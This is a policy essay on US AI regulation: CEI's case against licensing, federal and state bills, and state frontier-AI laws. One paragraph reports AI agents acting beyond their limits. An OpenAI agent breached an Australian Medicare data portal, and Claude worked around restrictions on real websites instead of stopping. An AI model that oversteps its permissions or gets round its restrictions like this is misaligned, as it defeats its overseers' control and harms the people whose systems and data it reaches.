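In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the Department of Energy in charge rather than create a new agency. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article critical of the bill, developers of advanced models would have to submit them for testing and approval before deployment and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a model without complying would cost $1 million a day. The department would also assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, "including potential nationalization".

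It is unclear whether CEI commented on the bill. Its case against licences would apply, though its objection to creating a new agency would not. Crews's fear of entanglement would also apply, because the programme collects companies' most valuable secrets and considers nationalisation. The argument from AI's many uses is weaker here, because the bill concerns advanced models and not every product that contains AI.

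Crews commented on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual gross receipts. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

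The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sanders AI plan would create panel with vast influence over economy* reproduces remarks Crews made to the Washington Examiner. He said that no commission could manage an entire sector of the economy, and he called the idea of a "business-government coalition or commission" with power over AI outrageous "on its face." His description is slightly inaccurate, since the bill reserves no seats for companies. His general worry still applies, because the commission would both restrain the companies and depend on their profits. Blocking a lucrative but dangerous product could reduce the payments that Sanders promises to every American.

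Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. In September, the Associated Press reported that Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry. That report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), covered a separate bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which was not the subject of Crews's June remark. The second bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department had written safety rules, and later systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It would create the department that CEI's 2025 agenda had rejected by name, and it would let regulators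 decide what the safety rules say, which Broughel had warned Congress not to do.

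## When CEI would accept regulation, and what it prefers

In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel accepts that new rules will be necessary where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly. He describes the evidence he would want before new rules are made and the milder measures he would consider before requiring a licence.

### The four-step test

Broughel takes his test from instructions that American regulators already work under, mainly an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993 and a 2003 guide from the White House budget office. He wants Congress to follow the same steps when it writes laws:

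1. Show that a problem exists. The evidence must reveal a severe or systemic failure, rather than a few anecdotes, and must support a theory of its cause.
2. Define the desired outcome. Officials should set a measurable goal, choose the data that will track it and fix milestones along the way.
3. List alternative solutions, including doing nothing, with a theory and evidence for each.
4. Rank the alternatives. Cost-benefit analysis weighs everything in dollars, cost-effectiveness analysis looks for the cheapest route to an agreed goal, and risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a rule removes with those it creates.

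The Blumenthal–Hawley licence fails this test as written, although the senators could have passed the first step for facial recognition. Broughel's own example of a problem is software that misidentifies people of some races more often than others, and he suggests that unrepresentative training data may be the cause. The framework's licence conditions include data governance, which at least addresses that cause. For general-purpose models such as GPT-4, the senators did not explain which harm the licence was meant to prevent. They set no measurable goal, although their public database of incidents would have supplied useful data. They proposed liability and transparency rules as additions to the licence, but did not ask whether those rules might make it unnecessary, and did not rank the options.

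Few bills in Congress would do much better on the test, so failing it does not make the licence unusually careless. The first step also defines market failure too narrowly. Broughel describes it as a need that businesses could meet at an acceptable price but don't, typically because of information gaps or difficulty acting together. He does not mention externalities, the harms a transaction causes to outsiders, which most economics textbooks treat as a central kind of market failure. Anyone applying the test to AI needs the wider definition, because the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model behind it.

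### Options short of a licence

Broughel's first alternative is to take no action. He then suggests repealing rules that hold back small developers, letting industry bodies regulate their members, relying on voluntary standards such as the federal guidance on AI risk, and using existing laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Howell (2026) similarly argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models.

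If these measures are not enough, Broughel would consider new rules, starting with the ones that leave firms the most choice:

- Disclosure rules make a company reveal certain aspects of its algorithms without dictating what they contain. He warns that they can still be burdensome if they bring intrusive audits or expose trade secrets.
- Financial incentives include grants, tax breaks, penalties and tradable permits.
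- Performance standards fix a result and leave the method open. A regulator could require a driverless car to recognise pedestrians with a certain accuracy, for example, without requiring a particular sensor.
- Registration or certification can take the place of a licence. These are the only options that he expressly calls less burdensome than licensing.

Some of these proposals are stricter than they look. Broughel suggests tradable permits for computing power, but permits have value only if the government limits the total. A newcomer might then have to buy permits from the established firms it hoped to challenge. A performance standard can also become a licence if a government body must confirm that a model meets the standard before release.

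He illustrates the range of choices with driverless cars. His nine options for making them safer include liability law, a federal accident database and mandatory testing before deployment. He warns against an analysis that considers only mandatory testing.

### Broughel's concessions

Broughel says that any proposal for a licence deserves "extreme skepticism" unless its advocates can explain how it would succeed, treat small firms and open-source projects flexibly, and make the law easy to repeal if it goes wrong. He suggests a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless Congress renews it, and would make renewal hard without strong evidence that the regime is working. He doesn't promise to support a proposal that meets these conditions.

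"Yet nothing of the sort has been offered," he adds. That is true of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework but slightly unfair to Altman, who had told the Senate he wanted a threshold and room for start-ups and open-source developers. The easiest condition for Congress to add would be a sunset clause.

Broughel concedes that the most stringent oversight can make sense when a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he considers it reasonable to legally restrict access to AI software that would probably give people easy access to ways of producing dangerous pathogens. Elsewhere he writes that a risk to humanity's survival might require measures such as strict licensing and audits.

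For open-weight models, this concession conflicts with his demand for flexibility. Since nobody can recall published weights, an effective restriction has to apply before publication. Broughel does not say which should take priority, but his reasoning about irreversible harm suggests that the concession should.

### Eight scenarios for advanced AI

For existential risks, Broughel adapts a framework that CEI's founder, Fred Smith, devised in 1997 during the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Smith asked whether the danger was real, how much damage it would do, and whether policy could avert it at a reasonable cost. He then distinguished prevention, which uses rules to stop a harm in advance, from resilience, which relies on markets and wealth to absorb and repair it. Broughel argues that resilience has a general advantage because it leaves society richer and so better able to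 cope with a wide range of dangers.

He applies Smith's questions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of activities. The first four columns below reconstruct his eight scenarios. The percentages are invented to show how likely each scenario might seem to a reader worried about AGI and to a sceptic.

| Is AGI feasible? | Risk | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Broughel's preferred strategy | Worried reader | Sceptic |
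|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Not applicable | Resilience | 5% | 40% |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience | 5% | 5% |
| Yes | Existential | At high cost | Either | 15% | 2% |
| Yes | Existential | At low cost | Either | 20% | 3% |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience | 5% | 5% |
| Yes | Moderate | At high cost | Either | 20% | 5% |
| Yes | Moderate | At low cost | Either | 25% | 10% |
| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience | 5% | 30% |

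Broughel infers that resilience should be the default because it is the better strategy in four rows and prevention is better in none. But counting rows treats them all as equally likely. The sceptic puts the combined probability of those four rows at 80% and the worried reader puts it at only 20%, so the count is no reason for either of them to change their mind.

Resilience also comes out ahead in those rows more or less by definition. In two of them there is nothing to prevent, because AGI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy can work. Broughel includes cases where prevention is impossible but none where recovery is. If he had included such cases, prevention would have come out ahead in some rows, because a society can't use its wealth to recover from its own extinction.

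The row on existential risks that can be averted at low cost is the hardest to accept. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and has a 10% chance of happening, and a rule costing 1 unit would cut the chance to 1%. The expected cost is 100 units without the rule and 11 with it. Broughel still accepts either strategy here, because he thinks prevention can backfire, for instance by stopping careful developers and leaving the field to malicious ones. If a backfire doubled the chance of catastrophe to 20%, the rule would have to backfire about 47% of the time for the two strategies to be equally good. Prevention might be that unreliable, but then it would be odd to call the desired outcome feasible at low cost.

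Broughel distrusts calculations of this kind. He warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses an enormous possible loss to justify any expense, however remote the danger. The warning is sensible for a one-in-a-billion risk but not for a 10% risk, and much of the dispute over AI is about which figure is closer to the truth. He also prefers resilience because of a presumption of liberty, which puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This political principle does not depend on the table, and it is a better basis for his default than the count of scenarios.

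Broughel's Kyoto example gives his argument little support. He says the United States roughly met its target without joining the treaty, but the target was 7% below 1990 emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory put 2012 emissions about 5% above the 1990 level.

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

CEI's writers argue that regulation has its own dangers. Broughel's example is golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He cites an estimate that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, causing many deaths in poor countries. Melugin (2023), in *We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation*, asked how many medical advances Americans were willing to give up to avoid problems that might never appear. A month-long review would do far less harm than a decade-long one, which is a reason to put deadlines in any licensing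 law.

The second danger is that other countries will not slow down. Melugin wrote that adversaries would ignore any restraints the United States adopted. Broughel feared that hasty regulation would let China "leap frog" America, and that pauses or bans could give an advantage to rogue states such as North Korea, or to terrorists and hackers. This argument had influence in 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that the president postponed the signing ceremony for his June AI order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

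The argument is convincing against a long pause that only American companies observe. It is less convincing against a short safety review, especially since China restricts its own companies too. Broughel notes that China already regulates personal data and disinformation. Since August 2023 it has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, largely to control political content. Melugin supports her case by noting that eight of the ten largest technology companies were American and none was European. But Europe's companies had fallen behind long before the European Union regulated AI, and smaller capital markets may explain as much of the gap as regulation does.

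Broughel also mentions groups that would steal advanced AI instead of building it. Developing AI faster does not protect against theft, because a company that builds a more capable model without securing it leaves thieves a more valuable target. Licence conditions on security could help prevent such theft.

### Waiting for evidence

Broughel says it may make more sense to "wait and see" and address risks as they emerge. He concedes that waiting could fail against existential risks, but he expects some early signs of trouble before a catastrophe. Melugin likewise assumed that people would have learned more about safeguards by the time existential threats became an immediate concern.

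Neither of them explains who would look for the early signs, or what would happen if the first clear evidence were a disaster. Waiting can also lead to worse regulation. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made this point about a 2026 government action against one company, evidently the export controls on Anthropic's models. It argued that officials, apparently caught by surprise, had improvised a heavy-handed response under laws written for other purposes, without due process for the company. Libertarians have as much reason as anyone to dislike that result. The group recommends legislation, and its commentary discusses a bipartisan frontier safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

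Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A randomised trial from the summer of 2025 was more reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Models have become much more capable since then, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

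Broughel would restrict access if software was likely to make pathogens easy to produce. The 2025 tests could not rule this out, but they did not show that it was likely, so by his standard they probably did not justify a licence. They would justify one under a standard that required developers to demonstrate safety first. The companies' safeguards were the kind of self-regulation he praises, but they were voluntary, so a competitor could choose not to adopt them.

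The evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is more concrete. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact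 minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents do not meet Broughel's condition for the strictest rules, because the known damage was neither devastating nor irreversible. But they largely meet the first step of his test, because two leading companies documented the same kind of failure repeatedly, which is hard to dismiss as a few anecdotes. A duty to report incidents quickly would have addressed the Australian delay more directly than a licence, since an agency could have approved the model in good faith and still not known what it did in June.

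### The state laws

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are closer to Broughel's alternatives than to licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's own published plan for assessing and limiting dangerous AI abilities.

California acted first, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced models to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers. Any frontier developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue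 must publish a framework. The law also provides for a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, which could make it slightly easier to enter the field.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

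Under these laws a developer can release a model without first getting a licence, and smaller firms are exempt from some or all of the duties. Disclosure, registration and different treatment by size are on Broughel's list. The Illinois audits fit it less well, because he warned that intrusive audits are burdensome and that new auditing bodies would probably favour the largest firms. Exempting smaller developers addresses much of the concern about favouring large firms.

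The mildness of disclosure rules is also their main weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks and still comply, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Publicity may embarrass such a company, but its customers have little reason to leave if the danger falls mainly on other people. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more favorable. Reason, a free-market group independent of CEI, praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs to address risks as they emerge, which is close to what "wait and see" would require in practice.

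CEI itself has been less favorable to state regulation, though its published position is general. In January 2026 Melugin signed a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. The signatories said state rules were often broad, vague and inconsistent, and that compliance costs kept small companies out of the market. They named no particular law, and Illinois had not yet enacted its law. Their complaint about small companies hardly applies to duties that begin at $500 million in revenue, though a large developer does face three sets of rules with different reporting deadlines.

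The letter would also be hard to justify under Broughel's test. Its signatories mention hundreds of state bills but do not estimate what the laws cost, set a measurable goal or compare preemption with milder options, such as asking states to agree on common reporting forms.
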